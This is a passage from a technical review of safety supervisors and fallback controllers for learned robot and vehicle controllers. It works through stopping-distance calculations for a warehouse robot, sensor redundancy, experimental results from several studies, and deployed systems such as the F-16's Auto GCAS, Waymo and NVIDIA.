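| S_h | How far the person walks, at 1.6 m/s, while the robot reacts and brakes | 2.88 m |
| S_r | How far the robot travels before it starts braking | 0.45 m |
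| S_s | The robot's braking distance | 1.125 m |
| C | How far part of the body can reach into the sensing field before detection | Depends on the sensor |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | Depends on the sensor |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's own position | Small here |

The first three terms add up to about 4.46 m, and the person's walking accounts for almost two thirds of it.

C can add a lot because a person can lean over a low scan plane with an arm outstretched while the scanner detects only their legs. Keyence's *Introduction to Safety Standards* gives the simpler ISO 13855 rule for fixed machines, which sets C for a horizontal field at 1,200 mm minus 0.4 times the field's height. For a plane 10 cm above the floor, C is 1.16 m, which raises the total to 5.62 m. The scanner on DirectIndustry has a protective range of 6.25 m, so it could only just cover this distance.

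*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* applies the formula to a robot arm and treats Z_r as negligible because the arm's position is known to about 0.1 mm. Z_d matters more because it includes errors from low scanner resolution and from aligning several scans.

*Safe physical HRI* uses half the robot's top speed in its calculations to account for the slowing during a stop. This is correct while the robot brakes evenly, but the robot is still at full speed during the reaction time, and halving the speed there would make the dock robot's distance 22.5 cm too short.

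Few warehouses can keep almost 5 m clear in front of every robot, so the robot has to slow down when people are near. At 0.5 m/s, the first three terms add up to only 1.56 m. The robot cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) use two fields to control the robot's speed. The robot moves at full speed when the outer field is clear and stops when someone enters the inner one, and its speed changes linearly between the two boundaries. One reason the paper gives for the linear change is that a safety assessor can easily understand it.

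A straight-line speed limit would also be safe for the dock robot. The required distance is 0.48 m when the robot is stationary and 4.46 m at full speed. Halfway between these distances, at 2.47 m, the line allows 0.75 m/s, for which the formula requires only 2.19 m. Because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, the line leaves more distance than the formula requires at every point between its two ends.

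### The standard for driverless vehicles

The dock robot falls under ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023), not the robot arm standard. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks and explicitly includes autonomous mobile robots. It has a clause on detecting people in the vehicle's path and a matching test. TÜV Rheinland (2021), a testing company, explains that the standard sets a performance level for each safety function, and that several functions rely on the brakes and above all on detecting people. A draft revision (ISO, 2026) was open for public comment until September 2026.

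A test in ANSI/ITSDF B56.5, the American standard for such vehicles, differs from the separation formula because it uses stationary objects. According to ASTM (2023), in the 2012 edition's test the vehicle drives at 50% and 100% of rated speed towards standard objects placed beyond its stopping distance. One is an upright cylinder, 70 mm wide and 400 mm tall, about the size of a lower leg. For a stationary object, the dock robot needs 1.575 m instead of 4.46 m, so a robot could pass the test and still be unable to stop in time for someone walking towards it.

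B56.5 also made an exception for objects that suddenly appear within the stopping distance, such as a pedestrian stepping out. Bostelman and colleagues tested this case by pulling objects across the path of a moving vehicle, inside its 2 m stop zone. In emergency stops, the vehicle always came to rest beyond the object's path, so it would have hit the object. The scanner was connected directly to the motor drives, but the vehicle had no mechanical brake and coasted to a halt. Controlled braking stopped it sooner. Stopping in time therefore depends on the brake as well as the certified output, which is why B56.5 requires a mechanical emergency brake that needs power to release.

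The tests were too imprecise to give a reliable detection distance. The vehicle's own data differed from an accurate laser reference by 0.5 m on average, so the researchers could not always tell whether the object was inside the stop zone when the scanner detected it.

Braking reduces harm even when it starts too late to prevent a collision. If someone steps out 1 m ahead of the dock robot while it is moving at full speed, and then stands still, the robot covers 0.45 m before it starts to brake and hits them at 1.07 m/s, with about half of its original kinetic energy. ASTM therefore advises vehicles to slow down as early as possible, even for objects inside the stop zone.

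### Stopping for either sensor or only for both

Suppose the dock robot has a safety scanner and a camera that detects people, and each misses one person in 1,000. The supervisor can stop the robot when either sensor reports a person, or only when both do.

If the misses are independent and either sensor may stop the robot, both miss the same person with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. But some misses may have a common cause, such as smoke in the aisle. If 5% of each sensor's misses come from a cause that affects both, the probability becomes

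0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051,

or about 5 in 100,000. That is fifty times worse, and 98% of the double misses now come from the shared cause. Improving either sensor's independent misses would hardly help. Reducing the shared part from 5% to 1% would bring the probability down to about 1 in 100,000.

If the robot stops only when both sensors detect a person, a miss by either one keeps it moving. It then fails to stop for about 2 people in 1,000, which is worse than using one sensor alone.

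Requiring both sensors to agree before the robot stops is meant to prevent false stops. Suppose each sensor wrongly reports a person once per eight-hour shift, for one second at a time. A robot that stops for either sensor makes two false stops per shift. If the false reports are independent, a robot that requires agreement makes only one false stop in 14,400 shifts. Common causes also raise this rate. If 5% of false reports come from something that affects both sensors, such as a cloud of dust, the robot that requires agreement makes a false stop once in 20 shifts.

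The table shows all the rules with 5% shared causes. The last row adds a third sensor and assumes that shared causes affect all three.

| Rule | Missed people per million, independent | Missed people per million, 5% shared | False stops per shift, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Either of two | 1 | 51 | 1.95 |
| Both of two | 1,999 | 1,949 | 0.05 |
| Any two of three | 3 | 53 | 0.05 |

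As with position sources, a third sensor mainly prevents false stops. With only two, the supervisor should stop the robot when either sensor detects an obstacle. Warehouse operators who cannot tolerate the false stops should improve the sensors or slow the robot before they consider requiring both sensors to agree.

The miss rate and the 5% are illustrative. To measure them, engineers would have to test both sensors on the same people and count the joint misses. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5 people in 100,000 go undetected by both sensors takes 60,000 encounters without a joint miss. The encounters would have to include dark clothing, kneeling workers, dust and sunlight in realistic proportions, because easy encounters don't reveal what makes both sensors miss the same person.

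Combining sensors also changes the response time and the conditions in which the system works. IEC TS 62998-1 (IEC, 2019), a specification for such combinations, has separate clauses on detection capability, response time and limits of use after fusion. Suppose the scanner responds in 0.09 s and the camera in 0.30 s. Only the camera can detect a hanging load, so the robot's speed must allow for the slower response, which adds about 0.32 m of travel at full speed.

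Recognising what is approaching can also reduce false stops. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that robots usually treat a passing vehicle like a person, and propose a shorter distance for vehicles. They estimate that the foot of a worker carrying a load and the wheel of a light vehicle can both press down with 50 to 60 kg, so a pressure-sensitive floor cannot tell them apart by weight alone. They tested thermal cameras instead and could detect a person up to 4 m away, which is less than the 4.46 m the dock robot needs at full speed.

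This kind of recognition is riskier than adding a sensor that can only stop the robot. If the camera misclassifies a person in thick clothing as a machine, the robot comes closer to that person than it otherwise would. IEC 61496-3 excludes complex classification of objects, so a scanner's certificate is not evidence that such a decision is correct.

### Independence from the controller

The supervisor's sensors must also fail independently of the controller's. If a dirty lens hides a person from the controller, a supervisor that uses the same camera will not detect the person either, and will let the robot drive towards them. Sharing a camera therefore makes the supervisor least likely to work when the robot needs it.

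A separate sensor removes this cause, but the two sensors may still share a power supply. A brief drop in battery voltage could restart both and leave the supervisor without data, so its outputs must default to a stop and the brakes must engage without power. The computers can also fail together. Virtual machines like those of Nesti and colleagues keep a software crash from spreading, but they still share a processor. A safety scanner avoids this problem because it evaluates its protective field on its own electronics and sends the stop signal over its own wires.

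Separate computers can also run the same faulty software. If the controller and the supervisor use the same driver to read distances, a driver bug that drops every reading below 0.5 m prevents both from detecting people within that distance.

Shared training data is harder to notice. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes a system that uses neural networks to locate people around a robot arm and adjusts the robot's permitted speed according to the result. If the dock robot's supervisor used such a network, and the engineers had trained it and the controller only on images of people standing and walking, both might miss someone kneeling to pick up a box. Giving the two networks different designs would not supply the missing images. A laser scanner has no training data, so it cannot share this weakness, but it has the blind spots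 described above.

Engineers can let the controller and the safety supervisor share a sensor if the faults that would affect both are detected automatically. If the controller navigates with data from the safety scanner, a broken laser is harmless because the scanner's self-test stops the robot. The self-test does not detect when the scanner misses black trousers below its reflectivity limit, so that case requires a second sensor that works on a different principle.

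### Certified stopping and ordinary software

Many robots use Nav2, an open-source navigation package. Its Collision Monitor reads lidars, depth cameras or sonar and slows or stops the robot when something comes too close. Nav2's documentation describes the monitor as broadly similar to a safety-rated system but without the same level of assurance. The monitor runs as ordinary software, so a crash, a busy processor or a wrong setting can delay or prevent a stop, and no certifier has established an upper limit on how often this happens.

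The Collision Monitor still has a clear advantage because it can use a depth camera to look for obstacles above a scanner's plane, such as a tabletop. It makes sense to use both and let either one stop the robot. The software handles obstacles that the scanner cannot detect and slows the robot early, and the certified scanner still stops the robot if the software fails.

A tutorial in the same documentation covers another layer, a commercial product called the 3Laws Supervisor. The product steers the robot around obstacles where possible and stops it only when necessary. The tutorial, which 3Laws Robotics sponsored, recommends using the product together with safety-rated systems.

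Some of the tutorial's settings make setup easier but can weaken the safety check. For cheap lidars, the tutorial suggests accepting scans with the wrong number of points and treating a reading without a range as infinitely far away. A dark trouser leg that reflects too little light then counts as empty space. Another option gives incoming messages a new timestamp, which can hide their true age. The tutorial advises switching this off for the safest operation but allows it for getting started. A robot might easily go into service with such settings still in place.

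### 3D sensors, radar and ultrasound

A certified 3D sensor would cover the biggest gap left by a horizontal scanner. IEC 61496-3 now includes devices with three-dimensional detection zones. Its tests include one for interference between two 3D devices of the same design, placed face to face or side by side. Such interference is a realistic common cause of failure in a warehouse, where two identical robots may meet head-on in an aisle.

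There is less evidence on detection. In NIST's 2010 experiments, 3D sensors on a stationary vehicle could detect stationary test objects, but researchers judged whether an object was detected by looking at the data themselves. Bostelman and colleagues acknowledged that a real vehicle would need an algorithm to make that judgment. The experiments show that 3D sensors can pick up overhanging obstacles, but they don't provide a miss rate for the calculation above.

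Radar and ultrasound are useful as second sensors because they fail for different reasons than laser scanners do. Ultrasound reflects from glass, and neither sensor is affected by how dark a person's clothes are. Radar also works through dust that scatters laser light. But thick, soft clothing absorbs some ultrasound, and metal racks can produce misleading radar echoes. IEC 61496-3 applies only to devices that emit their own near-infrared light, and is only a guide for other wavelengths. A radar or ultrasonic sensor therefore needs separate evidence of how well it detects, even if its electronics have the same performance level as the scanner's.

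## Simulation and robot experiments

A supervised robot can fail even if each of its parts passes its own tests, for example because a program runs late. Experiments can reveal such failures. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) note in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* that a safe supervisor is easy to design, because it can leave the fallback in charge all the time. Experimenters therefore need to measure both collisions and how much of the learned controller's performance remains.

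### A simulated drone over 104 hours

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a simulated drone that patrolled a city by flying repeatedly to randomly chosen points. The simulation ran the real autopilot's firmware and had no wind, and all the obstacles were stationary and on the map. Three supervisors ran at the same time. One checked planned routes against the map, another monitored the battery, and the third took over from the autopilot when the drone might hit something.

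The drone flew about 1,505 km in 104 hours. A fallback took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times. The drone crashed 34 times. Before each crash, the supervisor had switched to the fallback, but the fallback did not run soon enough to save the drone.

Desai and colleagues describe the 109 interventions as avoided failures, which suggests that the 109 exclude the 34 crashes. If so, the fallback came too late in 34 of 143 emergencies, or 24%. If the 109 include the crashes, it came too late in 31%.

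SOTER's theorem requires the fallback to run at least once in every decision period. The trial relied on the timers of an ordinary operating system, which do not guarantee this. At its average speed of 4 m/s, the drone travels a metre during a delay of 0.25 s. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when programs run, would prevent these crashes. That is plausible, but they left it for future work. Even 104 hours without a crash would show only, with 95% confidence, that crashes happen less than once in about 35 hours, so a hundred such drones could still have almost three crashes an hour.

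The trial also doesn't show how many crashes the supervisors prevented, because there was no matching run without them. Some of the 109 interventions were probably false stops, since SOTER always plans for the worst possible command. In a simulation, unlike with a real drone, the experimenters could restore the state just before each intervention, leave the controller in charge and see whether the drone crashes.

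On one route, the drone took 10 s on average with the controller alone, but it sometimes collided. It took 14 s with the supervisor and 24 s with the fallback alone. If the fallback was equally slow along the whole route, it flew the drone for about 29% of the distance and half of the time in the supervised runs. But in the 104-hour trial, the controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. The short route must have been unusually demanding, and the supervisor probably slowed ordinary patrols much less.

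Desai and colleagues also put bugs into the route planner so that some of its routes led through obstacles. The supervisor was meant to reject those routes, but Desai and colleagues do not report how many it rejected. They flew a real drone as well, but all the crash and intervention figures come from simulation.

### Earlier tests on ground robots

Two older studies of ground robots are now mainly of historical interest, but they dealt with blind spots and moving obstacles, which are still problems for warehouse robots.

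In *Collision Avoidance for Mobile Robots with Limited Sensing and Limited Information* (2015), Phan, Yang and colleagues at Stony Brook University simulated a small wheeled robot with eight distance sensors. Each sensor covers an angle of 10°, so the robot can sense less than a quarter of its surroundings. The gaps between the sensors' fields of view are 35° each, which makes them 48 cm wide at the maximum range of 80 cm.

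Their supervisor compensates for the gaps by assuming that obstacles have straight edges of at least a known length and corners no sharper than a known angle (70° in the tests). When a sensor detects one side of an obstacle, the supervisor calculates how far a corner could reach into the neighbouring gap. It stops the robot if the corner could be within 14 cm, the distance the robot can travel in one 0.5 s decision period.

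In simulations of the two situations that are hardest for this rule, the robot stopped just before the corner came within 14 cm, so it neither collided nor stopped unnecessarily early. But the simulated robot was a single point that could stop instantly, whereas the dock robot needs more than a metre to brake. People are also a problem, because a leg is too narrow to satisfy the assumption about edges and could fit entirely inside a gap.

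Musau and colleagues tested a supervisor for one-tenth-scale racing cars. It calculates every position the car could reach in a short time if it follows the controller's command. If this region touches a wall, an obstacle or the region predicted for another car, the supervisor switches to a fallback designed to avoid collisions. They tested the supervisor with several kinds of controller, including learned ones, and varied the speed and the number of opponents. They ran the experiments in simulation and on real cars, including races between two real cars.

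The supervisor predicts where an opponent will go by extrapolating its current speed and direction. This is reasonable for a fraction of a second on a racetrack, but risky in a warehouse. A person walking beside the dock robot at 1.5 m/s can turn towards it and be 0.75 m closer half a second later. The rule that Mitsch and colleagues verified avoids this risk by allowing for a person walking straight at the robot, but it makes the robot slow down more often.

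### A pendulum and a rover with neural networks

In SOTER's trial, the fallback ran late. Nesti and colleagues arranged their software so that only the learned controller was likely to be late. Their first test system was a rotating arm with a pendulum that a small neural network had to keep upright. The network ran under Linux, while the supervisor and fallback ran under a real-time operating system on their own processor core.

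The supervisor uses the angles and speeds of the pendulum and arm to calculate a single number, which is 0 at balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. It switches to the fallback when the number reaches 1 and returns control to the network once the number has fallen below 0.1. In one test, the network drove the pendulum towards instability after a strong push. The fallback took over and steadied it, and the network then resumed control.

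Nesti and colleagues timed 10,000 control cycles. Sending the pendulum's state to the network and getting a command back took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms, just within the 4 ms limit. The supervisor's calculation took less than 0.004 ms. The supervisor also checks every 2 ms whether the network has sent a fresh command and can use the fallback if not, so a slow network makes the control worse but need not make it unsafe.

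The supervisor takes a shortcut by testing only the present state, not the state that the next command could lead to. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad command could carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. They left out the prediction to save computing time, and because their estimated set is much smaller than the true one. The problem never occurred in their experiments. They also simulated starting points along the edge of the estimated set, with the model's parameters varied by 5%, and the fallback recovered from all of them. These results are reasonable evidence that the shortcut works for a laboratory pendulum. A robot near a dock edge does not need it, since the prediction takes one line of arithmetic.

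Nesti and colleagues' second system was a rover that had to drive down a corridor, avoid a few obstacles and stop at a QR code. The neural network used lidar distances and camera images. The supervisor used only the lidar distances and divided the space around the rover into three safety zones. It also passed the lidar data to the network, so an attacker who broke into the network's side could not change the data the supervisor received. They simulated such an attack. They conclude from the two systems that the fallback helps prevent faults caused by the learned component.

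The rover's supervisor had less predictable timing than the pendulum's because its side also ran Linux, and this weakened the rover's protection. The shared lidar is another weakness, because if it misses a glass door, the supervisor receives no camera images that might reveal the door.

### A six-tonne robot that navigates by camera

In *Robust Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework*, Heydari Shahna, Mustalahti and Mattila (2026) tested what happens when a robot's position estimate fails. Their 6,000 kg robot finds its position with a stereo camera, and its motion planner learned by trial and error in 30,000 simulated runs. The robot drove from goal to goal on asphalt and soft soil at no more than 0.25 m/s.

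The supervisor runs every 0.05 s and keeps the robot inside a circle around its start and its goal. It slows the robot at 85% of the circle's radius and brakes 10 cm from the boundary. It also brakes if

- the reported position jumps by more than 10 cm,
- the reported heading jumps by more than 0.10 radians, or about 6°, or
- no position arrives for more than 0.5 s.

After braking, the robot drives back to a safe inspection site and does not resume its task on its own.

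Heydari Shahna and colleagues injected one fault on each surface. Both times the supervisor detected the fault and braked, and the robot returned to its starting point. Two successes are weak evidence, because a supervisor that missed 77% of such faults would still catch two in a row about one time in 20. The researchers warn against treating the result as a general guarantee for other localisation faults, terrain or fault timings. They also note that the test area had no obstacles, that the robot moved slowly, and that another robot would need new supervisor settings.

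With these settings, the supervisor could miss a large position error that builds up over several checks. The robot moves at most 1.25 cm between checks, so a 10 cm jump in its reported position is clearly an error. But an error that grows by 8 cm per check never triggers the jump test, and it reaches 1.6 m after one second. Comparing the reported movement with the wheel speeds, which the robot already measures, would expose an error that grows this fast, although wheels can slip on loose soil.

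Smoothing can also hide a jump. The researchers filter the position data so that noise does not trigger the supervisor. If each new measurement moves the filtered position only a fifth of the way towards the measured value, a 40 cm jump looks like an 8 cm one at the first check, and like smaller ones after that. A jump test should therefore use the unfiltered position.

Heydari Shahna and colleagues prove that between two checks the robot cannot cross the 10 cm margin at the boundary, but they do not prove that it can stop within that margin. At their braking rate of 0.10 m/s², the robot needs 31 cm to stop from 0.25 m/s. To stop within 10 cm, it must have slowed to 0.14 m/s, so staying inside the circle depends on how much the supervisor reduces the speed before the robot reaches the margin.

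If the camera's position data stop, the robot can travel 12.5 cm before the 0.5 s limit expires and another 31 cm while braking. With the same limit, the dock robot would travel almost 1.9 m from full speed, which is one reason such settings do not carry over from one robot to another.

The robot's stopping accuracy is the most misleading figure. By its own position estimate, the robot stopped 3 to 4 cm from its goals, but a separate test of the same localisation system against an accurate satellite and inertial reference found typical errors of about half a metre. The robot could therefore report reaching its goal while half a metre away, and Heydari Shahna and colleagues say that the 3 to 4 cm does not measure absolute accuracy. The supervisor uses the same position estimate, so its 10 cm margin does not cover the error.

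The return to the inspection site depends on the same camera. In the tests, the robot drove back about 18 m after a fault. If mud had covered the lens, the robot would have had no position to navigate by. After a lasting localisation fault, braking and waiting for help is safer than driving back.

### Injected faults in a virtual greenhouse

The experimenters injected only two faults, so they tested few of the ways data can go wrong. Simulation makes it easier to test many more. In *AgriSense*, Saad Saoud, Doukhi and colleagues (2026) simulated a greenhouse in which a four-legged robot with an arm inspects and sprays strawberry plants. A neural network receives a camera image, a written instruction and climate readings. It proposes climate settings, a zone for the robot to visit, and whether to spray. Conventional programs then control the robot's movements.

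Before the network uses the data, a readiness check tests whether they are present, recent and synchronised. It rejected all 52 test inputs whose data were incomplete, too old or out of sync. Because it tests nothing else, it accepted all 64 inputs that contained extreme or non-finite values, and one input whose timestamps were in the future.

A non-finite value, such as infinity or "not a number", can defeat a safety check. A program may produce "not a number" when it divides zero by zero, and in most programming languages any "less than" or "greater than" comparison with it is false. Suppose the dock robot's supervisor contains the rule "brake if the distance is less than 1.275 m". If the distance is "not a number", the condition is false and the robot keeps driving. The rule "continue only if the distance is at least 1.275 m" would stop the robot. The two rules are equivalent for ordinary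 numbers, so tests with ordinary numbers will not reveal the difference.

The readiness check accepts data up to 2 s old. This may be acceptable for air temperature, but the dock robot travels 3 m in that time.

Saad Saoud and colleagues tested a separate guard that checks commands before a simulated robot carries them out. The guard rejected all 90 isolated faults, including old sensor data, non-finite commands, unreachable targets and lost connections. The researchers injected nine more faults during a spraying task, and each time the robot stopped and sprayed nothing further.

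The researchers counted the robot as safely stopped once it had stood upright and almost still for 0.5 s. In the nine spraying tests, it met this condition within 0.500 s, so it was already almost still when the fault occurred. The longest stopping time in the 90 isolated tests was 0.864 s. In two tests where a moving robot had to stop for an obstacle, it took 3.4 and 3.3 s. In one of these, it used up its entire safety clearance, and the simulation did not record whether it touched anything. The tests are therefore good evidence that the guard detects these faults, but not that the robot can stop in time from full speed.

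Repeating a test in simulation may also add little information, because ten tests that inject the same fault into the same program under nearly the same conditions will probably all have the same result. The 99 successes do not establish a failure rate for a real greenhouse, where sensors fail in ways that the test designers did not include.

The guard cannot determine whether a valid command is sensible. For example, an order to spray a healthy plant can be fresh, within range and easy to carry out. In a separate test of plant disease recognition, one image network was right on 99% of images from the collection used for training, but on only 27% of images from elsewhere. To catch a wrong diagnosis, the guard needs another source of information about the plant. This problem could not arise in the simulated missions because the test script supplied the diagnosis.

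### Filters for vision-language-action policies

The greenhouse network only proposes goals, whereas a vision-language-action policy produces the robot's movements directly. None of the experiments above put a safety filter on such a policy, and their results apply to it only partly. The greenhouse guard's tests for old data and non-finite commands would be just as useful. But a policy may plan many movements from one image, so the filter has to check each movement against newer measurements.

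A filter can also make a policy perform worse even when every change the filter makes is safe. Suppose a policy for picking up a cup was trained on demonstrations in which people moved the robot arm in a straight line. If the filter pushes the arm sideways to avoid a glass, the camera provides a view that was not in the demonstrations, and the policy may hesitate, miss the cup or keep pushing towards the glass. Experimenters therefore have to measure how often the robot completes its task as well as how often it collides.

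A good experiment would run the same tasks in four ways:

1. The policy without a filter.
2. The policy with a filter that receives exact object positions from the simulator.
3. The policy with a filter that estimates the positions from its own camera.
4. The policy with a filter that estimates them from the policy's camera.

Comparing the first two runs shows the effect of filtering when sensing is perfect. The third run shows how much protection ordinary sensing errors remove. In the fourth, the experimenters could cover the shared lens and count the extra collisions.

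The results would still depend on which rules the filter enforces. A filter that only prevents collisions can keep the arm away from a laptop, but it will not stop the robot from pouring water on it from a distance.

### Comparing the results

The experiments measured such different things that they cannot be ranked. The table compares those with detailed results.

| Experiment | Collisions or failures | False stops | Task performance | Reaction time |
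|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTER's simulated drone | 34 crashes in 104 hours | Not measured | 14 s for a route that took 10 s unsupervised | Fallback too late in all 34 crashes |
| Stony Brook's simulated robot | None in two scenarios | None in two scenarios | Not measured | Assumed instant |
| Nesti and colleagues' pendulum | Recovered from a strong push | Not measured | Network resumed control after the push | Network replied within 3.98 ms |
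| Heydari Shahna and colleagues' robot | Both injected faults detected | Not measured | Reached its goals, by its own position estimate | Data loss limit set to 0.5 s |
| Saad Saoud and colleagues' greenhouse | Command guard stopped all 99 faults | Readiness check accepted the one valid input | Completed 10 of 10 ordinary routes | Up to 0.864 s near rest, 3.4 s when moving |

SOTER's 34 crashes are the most useful result in the table because they come from by far the longest trial and reveal a specific weakness that engineers can fix. The shorter experiments had few or no failures, but rare failures were unlikely to occur in so little time.

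False stops received the least attention, although they largely determine whether a warehouse will keep a supervisor switched on. One accepted valid input is almost no evidence of how often the greenhouse's readiness check would reject good data. To show with 95% confidence that a check rejects fewer than one in 1,000 valid inputs, experimenters need to test it on about 3,000 varied valid inputs without a rejection. Such inputs are easy to collect from normal operation, so experiments should include them.

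The reaction times are not comparable either. The pendulum figure is the time the network took to reply, the heavy robot figure is a configured value, and the greenhouse figure includes half a second of standing still. For the dock robot, the relevant time runs from when a hazard appears to when the brakes take hold. Engineers should measure it with the computers under full load, when a fallback is most likely to run late.

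In five of the six studies, the supervisor received either the exact state or the same measurements as the controller. In the virtual greenhouse, the supervisor took the robot's position directly from the simulator. SOTER's supervisor read the same position data as the controller. The supervisor and controller shared a camera on the heavy robot, angle sensors on the pendulum, and a lidar on the rover. The Stony Brook supervisor relied on the robot's only ring of distance sensors. Musau and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the state and studied how much more cautious this made their supervisor.

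None of the supervisors in those five studies compared its state with an independent measurement, so the studies provide almost no evidence about redundant sensing. The greenhouse missions could not reveal even an ordinary localisation error.

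## Supervisors in deployed aircraft, cars and robots

The longest of these experiments lasted 104 hours, whereas the US Air Force has flown with a supervisor since September 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. Auto GCAS supervises a human pilot, which limits how far its record applies to learned controllers. Waymo and NVIDIA, which make self-driving software, put a supervisor over a learned controller, but their public descriptions are far less detailed.

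### How Auto GCAS decides when to take over

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths came from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot was disoriented or had passed out. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the magazine that the F-16 already had six warning systems but that its accident rate had not changed. An unconscious pilot cannot react to a warning, and pilots who got warnings too early ignored them or switched them off.

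Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, Auto GCAS finds the aircraft's position by satellite and inertial navigation, scans the map ahead of the aircraft and reduces it to a profile of the highest points. It keeps recalculating the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover now. When that path is about to touch the profile, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control to the pilot.

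Auto GCAS calculates a path because no single trigger altitude would suit every dive. Suppose an aircraft dives at an angle θ with its wings level, keeps a constant speed v and pulls up at n times gravity. Before it levels out, it loses a height of

(v²/g) × ln((n − cos θ) / (n − 1)).

An aircraft pulling out at 250 m/s and 5 g loses 450 m of height from a 45° dive and 750 m from a 60° dive. Doubling the speed quadruples both figures, and the aircraft loses more height if it must first roll its wings level.

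To find out how late the system could act, Burns's team had pilots fly towards the ground at many dive and bank angles. The pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 s from impact. The team therefore set the system to take over when 0.25 to 0.8 s of reaction time remains, which is too short for a pilot but enough for a computer. In the 45° dive, the aircraft loses 177 m of height per second, so it drops between 44 m and 141 m in that time. A 50 m error in the altitude or the map could exceed the smaller margin. The F-16 version also keeps a buffer zone above the terrain, the Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science (*How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*).

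The F-22's version uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of a terrain map. It doesn't need the aircraft's map position, but over mountains it depends on the pilot choosing the right altitude.

A fighter climbs well enough to need only one recovery manoeuvre. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains that slower aircraft need at least two more, a climbing turn to each side, so the supervisor has to choose which manoeuvre to use.

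Pulling up can also cause a mid-air collision. The laboratory developed a second supervisor to prevent this, which chooses from nine manoeuvres. The aircraft exchange data to coordinate where each one goes. The team then began combining the two systems, so that a jet avoiding another aircraft would not fly into a hillside. Desai and colleagues left a similar problem open for SOTER.

### Why Auto GCAS puts false alarms first

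The FAA VAIL Project ranks doing no harm as the system's first requirement, not interfering with the pilot as its second, and avoiding the ground as its third. If the system cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, it disables itself, because a recovery in the wrong direction could cause a crash. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

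Emergencies are so rare that even a low false alarm rate would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 600 F-16s each fly 200 times a year and one of those 120,000 flights needs saving. If a supervisor took over needlessly on one flight in 1,000, pilots would experience 120 false recoveries for each real one. Many would switch it off, as they can with Auto GCAS.

Copying this order would be a mistake for the dock robot, which can stop when its supervisor lacks good data. Leaving a pilot in charge is a reasonable default because the pilot is usually right, but a robot supervisor that disabled itself after a sensor fault would leave an untrusted controller in charge.

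Disabling Auto GCAS can be dangerous even with a pilot aboard. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on an F-16 that crashed in May 2023 describes a power fault that disrupted the navigation unit supplying both Auto GCAS and the pilot's main horizon display, so the pilot lost both in cloud.

### The official count of saves

The Air Force tested the system before deploying it, and Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries with no failure over 103 test flights. If those recoveries count as independent trials, the failure rate is below about one in 560 with 95% confidence. This bound applies to test conditions, not to an aircraft with a damaged navigation unit.

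The Air Force Research Laboratory, in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, says it has saved at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, as JNS reported in *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of fatal ground collisions, but doesn't explain how it arrived at that number.

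Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a clear save, in which a trainee lost consciousness under high acceleration and survived because of the system. Whether other cases count as saves depends on the definition. Popular Science found that the Air Force Safety Center counted three saves in F-22s while Lockheed Martin counted one. In one of the disputed cases, the system only sounded an alert and the pilot recovered without further help, but the Safety Center counted it because the pilot had been unaware of the descent.

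A count of saves leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and recoveries that weren't needed. The FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s with Auto GCAS had no accidents of the kind it is designed to prevent in more than eight years. This is better evidence than the count because the Air Force flew the same type of aircraft with similarly trained pilots before and after it introduced Auto GCAS. Changes in training or missions might explain part of the improvement, but earlier warning systems made no difference to the accident rate.

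### Waymo and NVIDIA

In Waymo's driverless taxis, a generative model proposes trajectories (planned paths with speeds). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a separate onboard validation layer that verifies them. A later post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, calls this layer a "separate, AI-based safety system" that uses techniques such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path would break a limit or risk a collision. Neither post describes the fallback for a rejected trajectory, which matters because a taxi on a motorway can't always just stop in its lane.

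Waymo says it uses the layer because it is hard to understand how a single network that turns camera pixels into steering commands makes its decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice-president of onboard software, told Axios for *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that even the best models "still hallucinate" and that a car can't undo the consequences. He also said that purely end-to-end systems had not met Waymo's safety standard at the scale at which it operates. Axios pointed out that Waymo wants the industry to adopt standards that favour its own long head start. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems, and Axios says advances in AI may prove that approach faster.

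The software NVIDIA announced for the Mercedes-Benz CLA also uses an end-to-end network for the main driving task. A second stack, which NVIDIA calls a "parallel classical safety stack", runs beside the network. In driving software, "classical" usually means that engineers wrote the decision rules. NVIDIA says it uses both because the network can learn humanlike driving from large amounts of data, while the second stack adds redundancy and keeps the car within defined safety limits. NVIDIA doesn't explain in the announcement how the second stack overrides the network. The system is level 2, which means that a human driver must also supervise it.

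### Learned and rule-based supervisors

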